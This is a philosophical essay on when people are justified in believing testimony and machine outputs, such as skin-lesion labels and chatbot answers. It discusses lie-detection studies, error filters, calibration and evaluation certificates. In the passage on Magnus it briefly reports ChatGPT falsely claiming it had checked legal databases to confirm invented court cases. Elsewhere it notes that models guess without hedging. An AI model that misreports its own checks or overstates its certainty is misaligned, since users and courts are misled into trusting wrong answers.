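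He appeals to social norms to show that most speakers are honest. Following Paul Faulkner, he says we can recognise a norm by how people feel when someone breaks it. Suppose a friend asks you what is troubling someone else, and you make something up because you have promised to keep it secret. You will probably feel guilty, and your friend would resent the lie if she found out. Other people may disapprove as well, even though you were in a difficult position. These reactions suggest a norm of telling the truth. People who break it risk losing prestige, help from others or even their place in the group. Most people also come to accept the norm as their own, so they feel some pressure to be honest even when nobody could catch them.

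Mona Simion reached a similar conclusion in 2021, starting from the norm that people should assert only what they know. In her view, the norm changes speakers' incentives, because those who follow it gain a good reputation and a better chance of help when they need it. It is therefore normally rational for speakers to follow the norm and for hearers to believe them.

These arguments make it likely that most speakers are honest, but they don't establish a value for *b*. The 90 red marbles are only an illustration. People may also follow a norm in some settings and routinely break it in others, as drivers do with speed limits. More importantly, *b* is the share of statements that are *true*, and honest people make mistakes. If 98% of speakers are honest, honest speakers are right 90% of the time, and everything the liars say is false, only about 88% of statements will be true. Fricker adds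 that testimony is too varied for its overall success rate to be informative. A neighbour is much more likely to be right about where she parked her car than about what caused her headaches.

Herbert's argument therefore works for subjects on which *b* really is high. It seems hard to rebut there, because a reliabilist who asks only that a process yield mostly true beliefs has no reason to object to a hearer whose beliefs are mostly true.

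### How well people detect lies

Experiments on lie detection suggest that one familiar kind of filtering does not help much. In a typical study, observers, usually students, watch short videos of strangers, half of whom are lying, and judge whether each is telling the truth. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review of 384 research samples found an average accuracy of 54%. Accuracy was also within a few points of chance when the observers were professionals, when the lies were high-stakes, and when the observers had known the speakers for a long time. Earlier reviews by Kraut and by Vrij put the average at about 57%.

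According to the formula, a filter of this quality achieves little. If observers accept 61% of truths and 53% of lies, they are correct 54% of the time when half the speakers are lying, and *t*/*f* is only about 1.15. When speakers tell the truth 95% of the time, this filter raises the share of truths among the statements the hearer accepts from 95% to 95.6%, and she rejects 39% of the true statements she hears.

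People also tend to judge that speakers are telling the truth, which makes them better at recognising truths than lies. In 1999, Levine and colleagues predicted from this that observers would score higher when more of the statements were honest. They had two students record six truthful and six deceptive statements and cut the recordings into sequences that were 75%, 50% or 25% honest. As predicted, observers scored highest on the most honest sequence and lowest on the least honest one. But this does not show that they got better at telling truths from lies, because the formula for correct answers gives about 58%, 54% and 51% for the three sequences with the same *t* and *f* as before. Someone who believed every statement would score 75%, 50% and 25%, so on the most honest sequence she would do much better than observers who tried to identify the lies.

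Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, uses such results against Fricker. He grants that people generally watch for signs of lying, but asks whether this does any good. It can work only if most lies come with real signs, people watch for those signs rather than others, and their judgements follow what they notice. The low scores suggest that at least one of these conditions fails. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, points to the signs themselves, because research has refuted the common belief that liars visibly give themselves away. Michaelian concludes that monitoring speakers is about as reliable as trusting them blindly. He contrasts this with memory, where he thinks monitoring does help the mind separate real memories from apparent ones.

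Simion has used the same kind of evidence against Graham's requirement of a reliable filter, but Herbert uses it differently. He is willing to suppose that monitoring is reliable outside the laboratory because most everyday speakers are honest. But blind trust would then be reliable for the same reason, as Michaelian argues. If speakers are not honest enough for blind trust to work, monitoring will not work either.

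This last claim is true of weak filters but not of filters in general. Suppose a process must give true beliefs 90% of the time to count as reliable. Blind trust meets that standard only when *b* is at least 90%. Monitoring with a *t*/*f* of 1.15 meets it once *b* reaches about 88.7%, so the filter makes a difference to reliability only between 88.7% and 90%. With a *t*/*f* of 3, monitoring meets the standard once *b* reaches 75%, so the filter makes a difference between 75% and 90%. A filter is therefore redundant for reliability when *b* is already high enough, and a poor filter is nearly useless, but a good filter can matter a lot for a mediocre source.

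The experiments also test only part of what people do. Herbert agrees that they concern visible behaviour and provide little evidence about weak monitoring, since observers have few relevant beliefs to compare with what a stranger on video tells them. Mercier's (2017) review of experimental work gives a more favourable picture of the rest. It concludes that people check messages against their background beliefs, adjust their trust to the source's competence and good will, and evaluate arguments critically. In *The evolution of testimony*, Michaelian replies to Sperber and his co-authors with more evidence from lie detection and with research on animal signals, and defends a more optimistic view of communication in the spirit of Thomas Reid. Where the dispute is about faces and voices, the evidence favours Michaelian, but it leaves open how much people gain by checking what a speaker says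 against what they already know.

### Whether the best available method is required

A defender of filters can reply that even if blind trust is reliable, filtering is *more* reliable, so hearers ought to filter. Herbert answers that a method can be better without being necessary. Suppose Fatima asks Katya what Katya ate three nights ago, and Katya says "pasta". Katya keeps a food diary, and checking it would reduce the risk that she has misremembered. But if Katya knows she had pasta and tells Fatima so, it seems Fatima knows it too, even without checking the diary.

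The defender would have to change the theory of justification to make filtering necessary. The changed theory, which Herbert calls *reliability consequentialism*, holds that a belief is justified only if the person formed it by the most reliable process available to her. The obvious problem is that the most reliable process available may still be bad. If one method gives true beliefs 5% of the time and all the others 3%, the 5% method would pass this test, even though its beliefs shouldn't count as justified. The defender can fix this by also requiring the process to be reliable in its own right.

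The repaired version is still too strict. Herbert imagines cheap spectacles that make vision more accurate than the naked eye. Once they were widely available, the repaired version would imply that nobody was justified in believing what they saw without them, even though their eyes worked as well as ever. It already implies that mental arithmetic doesn't justify belief, since nearly everyone carries a calculator in their phone. A clinician who looked at a lesion herself would lose her justification as soon as a slightly better machine became available in the next room.

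Goldman's condition on defeaters is more moderate. A belief is unjustified if another process available to the person would have led her to give it up, but not merely because a better process existed. Suppose the clinician knows that labels from camera B are often wrong but ignores this today. If her label came from camera B, using what she knows would have led her to set it aside, so her belief is unjustified. If it came from camera A, using that knowledge would have changed nothing, so her belief's justification is unaffected. Both results seem right. The condition gives a person who has a filter a reason to use it, but doesn't require anyone to acquire one.

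### Reasons other than reliability

Virtue reliabilists count a true belief as knowledge only if the person got it right through her own ability and not by luck. The ability that matters might be monitoring. Herbert replies that understanding speech is also an ability, as anyone learning a foreign language discovers, and that it may be enough. This reply seems weak when a clinician reads one word on a screen, because her reading skill explains why she believes that the lesion is benign but hardly explains why the belief is true. But a traveller's skill at understanding directions doesn't explain why they are correct either. Anyone who rejects the clinician's belief as knowledge for this reason should be prepared to reject a good deal of ordinary testimony as well.

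Herbert thinks a reliabilist can accept that Polyanna knows what she is told, provided she lives among very honest people. If that still seems wrong, the fault must be something other than unreliability. Perhaps she is irrational because she would hold on to a statement that clashed with everything else she believed, or perhaps her lack of curiosity about the truth is a vice. Herbert leaves room for requiring weak monitoring on such grounds, but denies that reliability is a reason to require it.

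The clinician is in a better position than Polyanna, though. She has read the test result, and she would stop believing the labels if the manufacturer announced a fault. Goldberg requires hearers to respond to reasons for doubt when they have them, so the clinician may meet this requirement even if she has no idea which labels are wrong. The filter thesis also requires a filter that separates right labels from wrong ones, and Polyanna's case doesn't support that additional requirement.

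Michaelian finds in Fricker's work a concern with *sensitivity* as well as reliability. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it, using the same method, had it been false. He treats reliability as a condition on justification and sensitivity as a condition on knowledge, so even if sensitivity gave hearers a reason to filter, that would not count against the reliability thesis. It may not give them one, because a good source can make a hearer's beliefs sensitive in much the same way as it makes them reliable. If a careful friend tells you that the shop is shut, your belief is sensitive even if you trust her blindly, because she would not have told you so if it had been open. A hearer's own filter helps only where the source would have gone wrong.

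Graham answers that filtering gives speakers a reason not to mislead. Liars who contradict themselves get caught, and people gossip about them. If nobody checked, dishonesty would be much less risky, and *b* might fall. Filtering could deter lies even if people are poor at spotting them as they hear them, since a contradiction may come out weeks later.

But the argument explains why a *community* needs people who filter. Polyanna can rely on everyone else to keep speakers honest, much as an unvaccinated person can benefit from living among vaccinated people. Even if this is unfair of her, most of her beliefs will still be true. To show that her belief is unjustified, Graham would need to appeal to something besides the effect of filtering on speakers. He could appeal to his view that entitlement depends on the hearer's filter working as it should. However, he also allows that understanding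 might confer entitlement without a filter if it turned out to be reliable on its own.

### Base rates without shame

Herbert writes about human speakers, and his reason for expecting a high base rate does not apply to a lesion system, which cannot feel shame or lose friends over a wrong label. But the redundancy argument requires only that the base rate be high, whatever the cause. A test on biopsied lesions can show that *b* is high if the tested photographs resemble those of the clinic's patients. In one way this is better evidence than Herbert has for people, because the testers counted the errors, while he infers from the existence of a norm that people make few.

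This is a serious difficulty for the filter thesis, which requires a filter even when a belief satisfies the reliability thesis. In those cases, enough of the unfiltered labels are already true. A filter might raise the share of true labels, but reliabilism does not require that. Anyone who defends the filter thesis about *justification* must therefore rely on some idea of rationality or good conduct in inquiry, and then show why it requires a filter that sorts this system's outputs when the clinician already has the test result and an open mind about bad news.

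The lack of a speaker also removes the main reason Sperber and his co-authors give for vigilance, because the system has no interests of its own that a false label could serve. The remaining reason to check is that the system may be incompetent, and whether a check is worthwhile depends on the time and money it takes. Glancing at the camera's name takes almost none, while a biopsy for every patient would take a great deal.

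Still, unlike a test, the human norm keeps working when conditions change. A dermatologist who is asked about a rash she has never seen may say that she doesn't know, partly because she would be embarrassed to be wrong. If speakers assert only what they know, as Simion's norm requires, they do some of the filtering themselves before anyone hears them. A system with only two labels will give one of them to any photograph, even a photograph of a shoe. Its designers can add a third output, "uncertain", for scores near the border, but they have to decide to do so, and the score may be misleading on unfamiliar images. A high *b* for the tested conditions therefore gives less assurance about new ones than an honest expert's record does.

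Chatbots are a mixed case. They learned largely from text by people who were under some pressure to tell the truth, so the norm may have indirectly affected their answers. But that pressure acted on the original writers, and nobody is under it when a chatbot combines their sentences into a new claim about a drug dose.

Graham's point about deterrence does apply to a machine's developers, who can be embarrassed, lose customers or face lawsuits. If clinicians notice and report wrong labels, the developers have a reason to correct the system, and the clinicians' filtering then helps to keep *b* high for everyone. This works only if clinicians can notice the errors. Since a missed melanoma can stay hidden for so long, most of the pressure would have to come from people who compare labels with biopsies.

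The case for a filter is stronger when the system is not reliable enough by itself. If the clinic had only camera B, whose labels were right 68% of the time, the reliability thesis would give the clinician no justification for believing them. A filter with a *t*/*f* of 3 would raise the share of right labels among those she accepted to about 86%, and one with a *t*/*f* of about 9 would raise it to 95%. With a filter that good, she could justifiably believe the labels she accepted, which the system's record alone would not allow, as long as she had evidence that her filter was that good on this system's mistakes. Mercier warns that even vigilance that serves people well may lag behind new challenges, so a record of success with human speakers would not be enough evidence.

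## Why a filter may have to be fitted to one system

The clinician already has filters of a kind from years of deciding which colleagues, patients and newspapers to believe. If these filters work equally well on machines, she does not need one fitted to the lesion system.

### The argument in steps

The case for fitting a filter to a single system runs as follows:

1. How reliable a filter is depends on where a person uses it. Herbert makes this point about ways of forming beliefs in general, and applying it to filters is a small further step.
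2. People's filters developed on human speakers. Graham describes how this happens in childhood, and Sperber and his co-authors suggest that some of it draws on abilities for choosing partners.
3. The signs that give away a mistaken person are often missing from a machine's mistakes. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues this about chatbots.
4. Machines also differ from one another in how often they go wrong and when. Magnus holds this too.
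5. So a filter that works on people may fail on a machine, and one that works on one machine may fail on another.
6. So anyone who relies on a filter to justify believing a system's outputs needs one that works on that system, and its success elsewhere does not show that it does.

Steps 5 and 6 are inferences from the other steps that none of these authors seems to have drawn. They concern what a filter must be like if someone needs one. Herbert's argument that a filter is redundant still stands when a system's base rate is high.

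### What a badly fitted filter costs

Suppose the clinician's filter accepts 70% of the lesion system's right labels and 80% of its wrong ones. Of the 1,000 test labels, she keeps 665 right ones and 40 wrong ones, so 94.3% of the labels she believes are true. If she had believed every label, 95% would have been true. The labels she set aside were right more often than the ones she kept, since 285 of those 295, nearly 97%, were right.

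This can happen when the sign she relies on indicates error in her colleagues' labels but not in the machine's. Her colleagues often mislabel blurred photographs, so she is wary of labels on them. But suppose the system labels blurred photographs well and does badly when there is a ruler in the picture, and people who use rulers also tend to take sharp photographs. Then she would reject many good labels and accept many bad ones.

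A filter lowers the share of true beliefs whenever it accepts a larger share of the wrong outputs than of the right ones, whatever the base rate. The drop here is under one percentage point, which hardly matters by itself. The bigger problems are that she has given up 285 true beliefs and may now think the labels she kept are especially safe.

### Familiar ways of judging a source

Magnus goes through five methods that people use to judge claims they find online, and argues that each works poorly on chatbots.

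Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be an established authority of the kind people trust, because it models what people write but not the world they write about. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing fake court cases generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and received a reply claiming that it had checked the legal databases, which it had no way of doing.

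People also judge a writer's knowledge by style. This is fairly reliable for human writers, because someone who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a chatbot can produce the same style whether or not the physics is right.

Magnus accepts that people can still use a claim's content to reject absurdities. ChatGPT once told him that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, is named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even someone who doesn't know the thesis can see that two of those names are wrong. But accepting a claim because it sounds plausible is riskier with a chatbot than with a person, because people usually indicate when they are only guessing and a chatbot may not.

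Another method is to test a source on questions you can already answer and then trust it on related ones. This works with people because a person's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where yours does. ChatGPT gave Magnus fairly good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic closely related to the thesis, and then terrible ones about the thesis itself. When he instead asked about the thesis at the start of a session, it replied that it had no information. So the test questions had made its later answers worse.

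Finally, people compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that someone who will consult traditional sources anyway has little reason to ask a chatbot.

Some of this has dated. Magnus tested the ChatGPT of 2023, and many current chatbots can search for sources and cite them. The citations don't remove the problem, though, because a chatbot can misrepresent a source or invent one, as Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should I Trust This?*

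Magnus's point that comparing chatbots adds little is also in tension with step 4. If it does add little, this is presumably because chatbots tend to make the same mistakes, and in that case a filter learned on one would work fairly well on the others. Magnus also says that even if ChatGPT were reliable to some degree, nothing would follow about Gemini, Google's chatbot. Both claims could be true if chatbots have different error rates but tend to go wrong on the same questions. Magnus offers no measurements of error rates or overlap, so he supports step 3 better than step 4. Duede's observation that networks with equal test scores can behave differently in use is better support for step 4.

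### The user and the machine together

Schmidt and Blatt reach a similar conclusion within reliabilism. They argue that the process that has to be reliable includes the user, because what a person ends up believing also depends on what she does with the output. Durán and Formanek instead treat reliability as a property of the computer process.

In one example, a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may take this to mean that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same display can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

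They distinguish "computer reliability", how often the machine's results are correct, from "human-computer reliability", how reliable the user and machine are together. They give no formula, but the one for filters fits. Computer reliability is *b*, and human-computer reliability is the share of the outputs the user accepts that are true. If she accepts everything, the two are equal. The user and machine together are more reliable than the machine alone if her filter is well fitted, and less reliable if it is badly fitted.

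Users of the KIARA robot's radiation map clearly need to know the limits of that particular system. The map detects radiation only from solid objects, so a police officer searching a contaminated laboratory could take a clear area on the map to be safe when the source there isn't solid. In its present state, the map may also fail to show alpha or beta radiation where gamma rays overlie it. Schmidt and Blatt say that the officer needs a trained ability to trust the map in some situations and distrust it in others. This ability is very nearly a fitted filter, and the officer could not have acquired it from experience with human speakers.

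Still, they treat this ability as something the officer needs in order to be reliable, not as a condition in addition to reliability. If one room in a thousand had a leak, an officer who knew nothing about the map's limits would still be right almost every time. In a suspected bomb laboratory, leaks might be common, and the same officer's beliefs would then be unreliable. The example supports the need for a fitted filter where the machine's blind spots come up often, which is a narrower claim than the filter thesis.

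### Whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones

If ordinary filters carried over to machines, people should be fairly good at spotting a chatbot's mistakes. Several recent experiments have tested this.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read a language model's answers and explanations for 40 questions each, and to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers picked questions on which the models were right between 50% and 63% of the time. They measured how often participants rated a right answer above a wrong one, the same kind of score that Wu and Zhang reported. Guessing would score 0.5. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.59 or 0.60.

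GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the version of GPT-4o in that experiment are now old, but work with newer models has found much the same. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem. They gave high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong. They paid participants a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the problems and answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), the third a summary of that trace, the fourth an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth arguments for and against the answer.

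In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge 15 pieces of reasoning by GPT-5, seven of which contained planted errors. The table gives the shares of right and wrong outputs that people accepted in each experiment.

| What people saw | Right ones accepted (*t*) | Wrong ones accepted (*f*) | *t*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
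| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Answer and summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |
| Friedman and colleagues: short output | 71.5% | 75.5% | 0.95 |
| Medium output | 81.1% | 45.8% | 1.77 |
| Long output | 79.5% | 69.3% | 1.15 |

Most of these ratios are not much better than the 1.15 that people achieve when they watch strangers for signs of lying. If a source is right 95% of the time, even the best of Palod and colleagues' conditions would raise the share of right answers among those people accept to only about 96.5%, and people would reject a third of the right answers.

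There is only weak evidence that the filter makes things worse for short outputs. The 95% confidence intervals for the two acceptance rates, 53% to 85% and 58% to 87%, overlap almost entirely. Splitting the fifteen items by length and correctness also leaves only two or three in each group, and those few may have been harder.

Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 American adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the errors were serious. One answer advised watering a snake plant every day, and another gave the starting dose of a blood-pressure drug as 500 mg twice a day, when the correct one is 100 mg. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and of wrong answers at 3.63. In the researchers' separate survey of 1,000 AI users, 95% were at least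 somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy.

Some results are better. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed a series of 18 responses by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 599 people, who rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the true answers. But the researchers had prompted the models to write those hallucinations, and a falsehood a model produces on request may look different from one it produces by mistake. If step 1 is right, success with one kind is only weak evidence of success with the other.

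People also tend to be wrong when the machine is wrong. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), participants answered 67% of questions correctly when the assistant was right and 25% when it was wrong. They were slightly more confident when it was wrong, perhaps because intuition misleads people on those questions.

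Knowing the subject seems to help if the knowledge is real. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw no explanation and said they knew the answer at once judged 80% of the machine's answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. Feeling knowledgeable is less useful. Steyvers and colleagues found no clear advantage for people who rated their expertise highly, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who rated themselves as more familiar did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

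Some users believe they have a filter for one chatbot. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), one said that ChatGPT seemed more correct on logical or factual questions than on social analysis, and another noticed errors because they came with "a weird way to say it". These are rudimentary fitted filters, but nobody checked whether they worked.

### Length and confident wording

People do respond to features of an answer, but often to features that carry little information about whether it is true.

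When Steyvers and colleagues lengthened the explanations, people became more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". In the study by Friedman and colleagues, participants did best on outputs of medium length, so performance did not steadily rise or fall with length.

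Explanations that people like can also mislead them. When participants in Palod and colleagues' study found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but their judgements were right only 56% of the time. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, but in their data the traces seem to have helped a little. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost the same share of wrong ones. With about 100 judgements of each kind per group, differences of a few points could be chance.

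Confident wording strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual participants decided whether to rely on an answer or look it up themselves. They relied on confidently worded answers 55% of the time in one language and 79% in another. The study estimates the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying this rate by the share of confidently worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o, the result was about 7% in one language and nearly 12% in another. This assumes that people have no filter and rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones.

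Looking for hesitation does not work well either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) describes a test of five models on questions that left out what they were about. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their wrong guesses contained hedges no more often than their other wrong answers, and the models rarely mentioned what they had assumed. One would expect a human adviser making such a guess to show some sign of doubt.

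### A system's own confidence score

Many systems compute a number that could filter their answers better than their users can. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues used the highest probability the model assigned to any option as its confidence. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true". These scores ranked right answers above wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time, compared with about 60% for the people who read the explanations. So the models' probabilities contained useful information about their errors that was missing from their wording.

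To use a score as a filter, a person accepts outputs above some threshold and sets the rest aside. Suppose the lesion system shows a score with each label, and its 1,000 test labels fall into three groups:

| Average score | Labels | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| 90% | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| 70% | 100 | 81 | 81% |

If the clinician accepts only labels in the top group, she keeps 73% of the correct labels and 14% of the wrong ones. The ratio *t*/*f* is about 5, better than any in the experiments, and 99% of the labels she accepts are correct. But she has to assess 300 patients another way, and most of them had correct labels.

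A score is *calibrated* if it matches the share of right answers, so that outputs with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the outputs into groups by score, take the gap between the average score and the share right in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

error = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |scoreₘ − accuracyₘ|

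Here *n*ₘ is the number of outputs in group *m* and *N* is the total. A perfect score is zero, and the lesion system's score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.11, or 0.015.

A filter needs right outputs to score higher than wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't ensure that. A system that showed "95%" with every label would have a calibration error of zero on the test, but its score wouldn't help the clinician decide which labels to trust. A system that showed 60% with every right label and 50% with every wrong one would have a large calibration error, about 0.4, but she could use its score to catch every mistake.

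The average can also hide large errors in particular conditions. A constant figure of 95% would be 27 points too high for camera B, whose labels were right 68% of the time, and three points too low for camera A.

A threshold that works for one system may not suit another. Steyvers and colleagues found that the two models tested on multiple-choice questions were overconfident, while the one tested on short answers was somewhat underconfident. A user who had learned to discount an overconfident model's scores would discount the underconfident one's too much. Because the questions also differed, it's unclear whether the models or the questions caused the difference in confidence, but the user would have to adjust either way.

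She also has to read the score correctly. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about confidence percentages in chatbots. Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the proportion of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In the large experiment, confidence labels and percentages had only small effects on people's judgements. But the researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the experiment doesn't show how much accurate labels or percentages would help.

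Steyvers and colleagues came closer to testing that. They had collected ratings of explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's score. In those cases people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. This result is to be expected of a filter, since it shows people when to suspend judgement but not what to believe instead.

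A network's confidence score can be high on an unfamiliar input even when its prediction is wrong. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) built a filter for this problem in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*. They argue that high average accuracy does not justify relying on an individual prediction. For each new input, their filter searches the network's training data for similar examples, comparing both the inputs and the patterns they produce inside the network. If the similar examples all have the label that the network chose, the filter outputs "I know". If they have different labels, including that one, it outputs "I may know". If it finds no similar examples, or none with that label, it outputs "I don't know".

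This filter would probably catch the photograph of a shoe given to the lesion system. It would help less with the Covid detector that relied on the backgrounds of x-rays, because the similar training examples might share both the misleading background and the label. The filter is fitted to one network because it uses that network's training data and layers, so it can't be used unchanged on another network.

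### Whether general checks are enough

One objection is that people don't need a filter fitted to each machine because some checks work on any source. A reader can check whether an answer contradicts itself, whether its conclusion follows, and whether it fits what she already knows.

The experiments give some support to the view that a filter can work without being fitted to one system. Asking for arguments on both sides is a general technique, and in Palod and colleagues' experiment it gave the best ratio of right to wrong answers accepted. In Warren and colleagues' physics example, the wrong answer came from multiplying force by mass instead of dividing. Anyone who remembered Newton's second law could have noticed the error, whichever chatbot had written it.

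However, people don't always use a check that is available to them. Friedman and colleagues planted each error in the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact, so a reader could have caught it by asking whether the conclusion followed. Participants still missed about three-quarters of the errors in the short outputs and nearly half of those in the medium ones. And some errors, such as a neatly reasoned wrong dose or a wrong one-word label, show no sign in the output that a reader could detect.

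The objection also misreads what fitting requires. A filter is fitted to a system if it works well on that system, wherever the filter came from. A coherence check that caught most of a chatbot's mistakes would be fitted to that chatbot even if teachers had long used the same check on their students. Step 6 rules out assuming that the check works on a new system because it has worked elsewhere. The defender of general checks can accept this and still be right that many people already have a filter good enough for many systems. Tests would have to show this, and the tests so far suggest that most people's unaided checks are weak.

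Some general checks work on almost any system. A biopsy can check a lesion's label equally well whichever system produced it, but the doctor then believes the biopsy result, and the label has only helped her decide whom to test.

### What counts as one system

Fitting a filter to one system assumes that we can say what counts as the same system. Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets", because their developers may retrain or adjust them between conversations, even between major updates. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or its developers may have fixed only that answer. Its accuracy also depends on the topic, the wording of the question and what the user asked earlier. If every such difference makes a new system, nobody will ever have a fitted filter, but if none does, a filter can stop working while the system counts as the same. This difficulty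 resembles the generality problem, but concerns systems instead of processes.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used an AI assistant to answer questions about videos. In the last round, the researchers silently replaced the assistant for some participants with one that gave wrong answers. Those participants' accuracy fell to about 20% on questions where they had not watched the relevant part of the video, but their confidence hardly changed. Their good experience with the first assistant was not evidence about its replacement.

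The boundary could be drawn by the filter's performance, though none of these papers proposes this. Two versions would count as the same system for a given filter if the filter accepts about the same shares of right and wrong outputs from both. The clinician's habit of distrusting camera B still works if the manufacturer changes the colour of the lesion system's screen, but it may become useless if the manufacturer retrains the network on thousands of camera B photographs, even if the product keeps its name and version number. Whether two versions count as the same system can differ between filters, since an update may make a rule about cameras fail without affecting a rule about hair.

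We can then find the boundary by testing, without having to decide in the abstract whether a new prompt or a search tool creates a new system. But the user still can't tell when to test again. Developers know when they have changed something and could announce it. Changes caused by the user's earlier questions are harder to handle, because nobody can test every possible conversation, and a filter for chatbots would have to work across a wide range of them.

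### Whether the demand is too strict

If a belief is justified only when the person has a fitted filter, very few people are justified in believing anything because a machine produced it. Of the 1,000 AI users in Warren and colleagues' survey, only 14 said they always verified a chatbot's answers, and 39 said they never did. The rest checked sometimes, mostly by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. In the experiments, people judging answers unaided were not much better than chance. The clinician who has read a sound test on 1,000 photographs would not meet this requirement either, nor would someone who reads a thermometer without knowing when thermometers go wrong.

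A defender could accept this and say that most people believe machines too easily. That may be true of chatbots on difficult questions, but it is hard to accept for thermometers. Critics of strict reductionism raised a similar objection about small children.

The demand for a filter is more plausible if it is limited to cases where blind acceptance is not reliable enough, such as labels from camera B or a chatbot's answers on subjects where it is often wrong. The thermometer then needs no filter. A reliabilist can accept that when a machine's record is too poor to justify belief by itself, justified belief in its output requires a filter that works on that machine, but this is no longer the filter thesis.

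Even this limited demand is hard for one person to meet. The clinician would have had to compare hundreds of camera B's labels with biopsies to learn that the labels were often wrong. Somebody who had studied the radiation map could explain its limits to the police officer, so the officer did not have to discover them by experiment.

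## How an evaluation certificate can supply a filter

The people who tested the lesion system have already compared its labels with biopsies, and they could share their results in an evaluation certificate. In such a document, an identified issuer, the certifier, describes how it tested a named system, how well the system did and where it fails.

The overall success rate in a certificate is evidence that the system is reliable, which the reliability thesis requires. Error rates for particular kinds of case can also help a user decide which outputs to reject. A certificate supplies a filter only if it contains such a breakdown, or other information that separates bad outputs from good ones.

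### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Suppose the certificate gives the results for each camera, and the clinician believes labels from camera A but sends patients photographed with camera B to a dermatologist. This rule is the camera filter from earlier, with a *t* of about 0.93 and an *f* of 0.36. Of the 900 labels she believes, 98% are true, so the odds that one of them is right are 49 to 1, up from 19 to 1 without the filter.

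In exchange, the dermatologist has to review 100 patients, of whom 68 had correct labels and 32 had wrong ones. In a random sample of 100 patients, only about five would have had wrong labels. The breakdown by camera therefore makes each review more than six times as likely to catch an error, even though the system itself is no better.

A certificate that gave only the figure of 95% could not support this rule. All three systems below have that overall score.

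| Camera A labels right (of 900) | Camera B labels right (of 100) | Share right if she believes only camera A |
|---|---|---|
| 882 | 68 | 98% |
| 855 | 95 | 95% |
| 850 | 100 | 94.4% |

With the system in the middle row, the rule does no better than rejecting labels at random. With the system in the bottom row, it makes her beliefs slightly less accurate, because every label she sets aside is right. She can't tell from the overall figure which of these systems she has.

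The breakdown is also more useful to other clinics. At a clinic that uses each camera for half its patients, only 83% of the labels are right, but 98% of the camera A labels are still right, provided the patients resemble those in the test. The filter's figures change a great deal. Among the labels for 1,000 patients there, it would accept 490 of the 830 right ones and 10 of the 170 wrong ones, so *t* is 0.59 and *f* is 0.06. A certifier should therefore publish the rate for each camera and let clinics work out the other figures from the share of their patients on each camera.

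### What a certificate has to contain

The clinician's rule works only for the system the certifier tested, so the certificate must identify the exact version. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed so that each weight (a number the network learns in training) is stored in 4 bits. This version answered 51.4% of a set of exam questions correctly, while a less compressed version with a different limit on text length answered 58.9% correctly. Someone who knew only the model's name could not tell which score applied.

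The certificate must also explain how testers marked the outputs. Part of that gap came from answers the marking program could not read, and leaving them out raised the compressed version's score to 57.4%. For lesions, the certificate should explain who made the diagnoses that counted as correct and how testers handled photographs on which pathologists disagreed.

The conditions of the test matter for the same reason. The clinician needs to know which cameras the testers used, which patients they included and how they chose the photographs. If the test included no children, this should appear on the certificate, because she can't assume that the 98% applies to a child.

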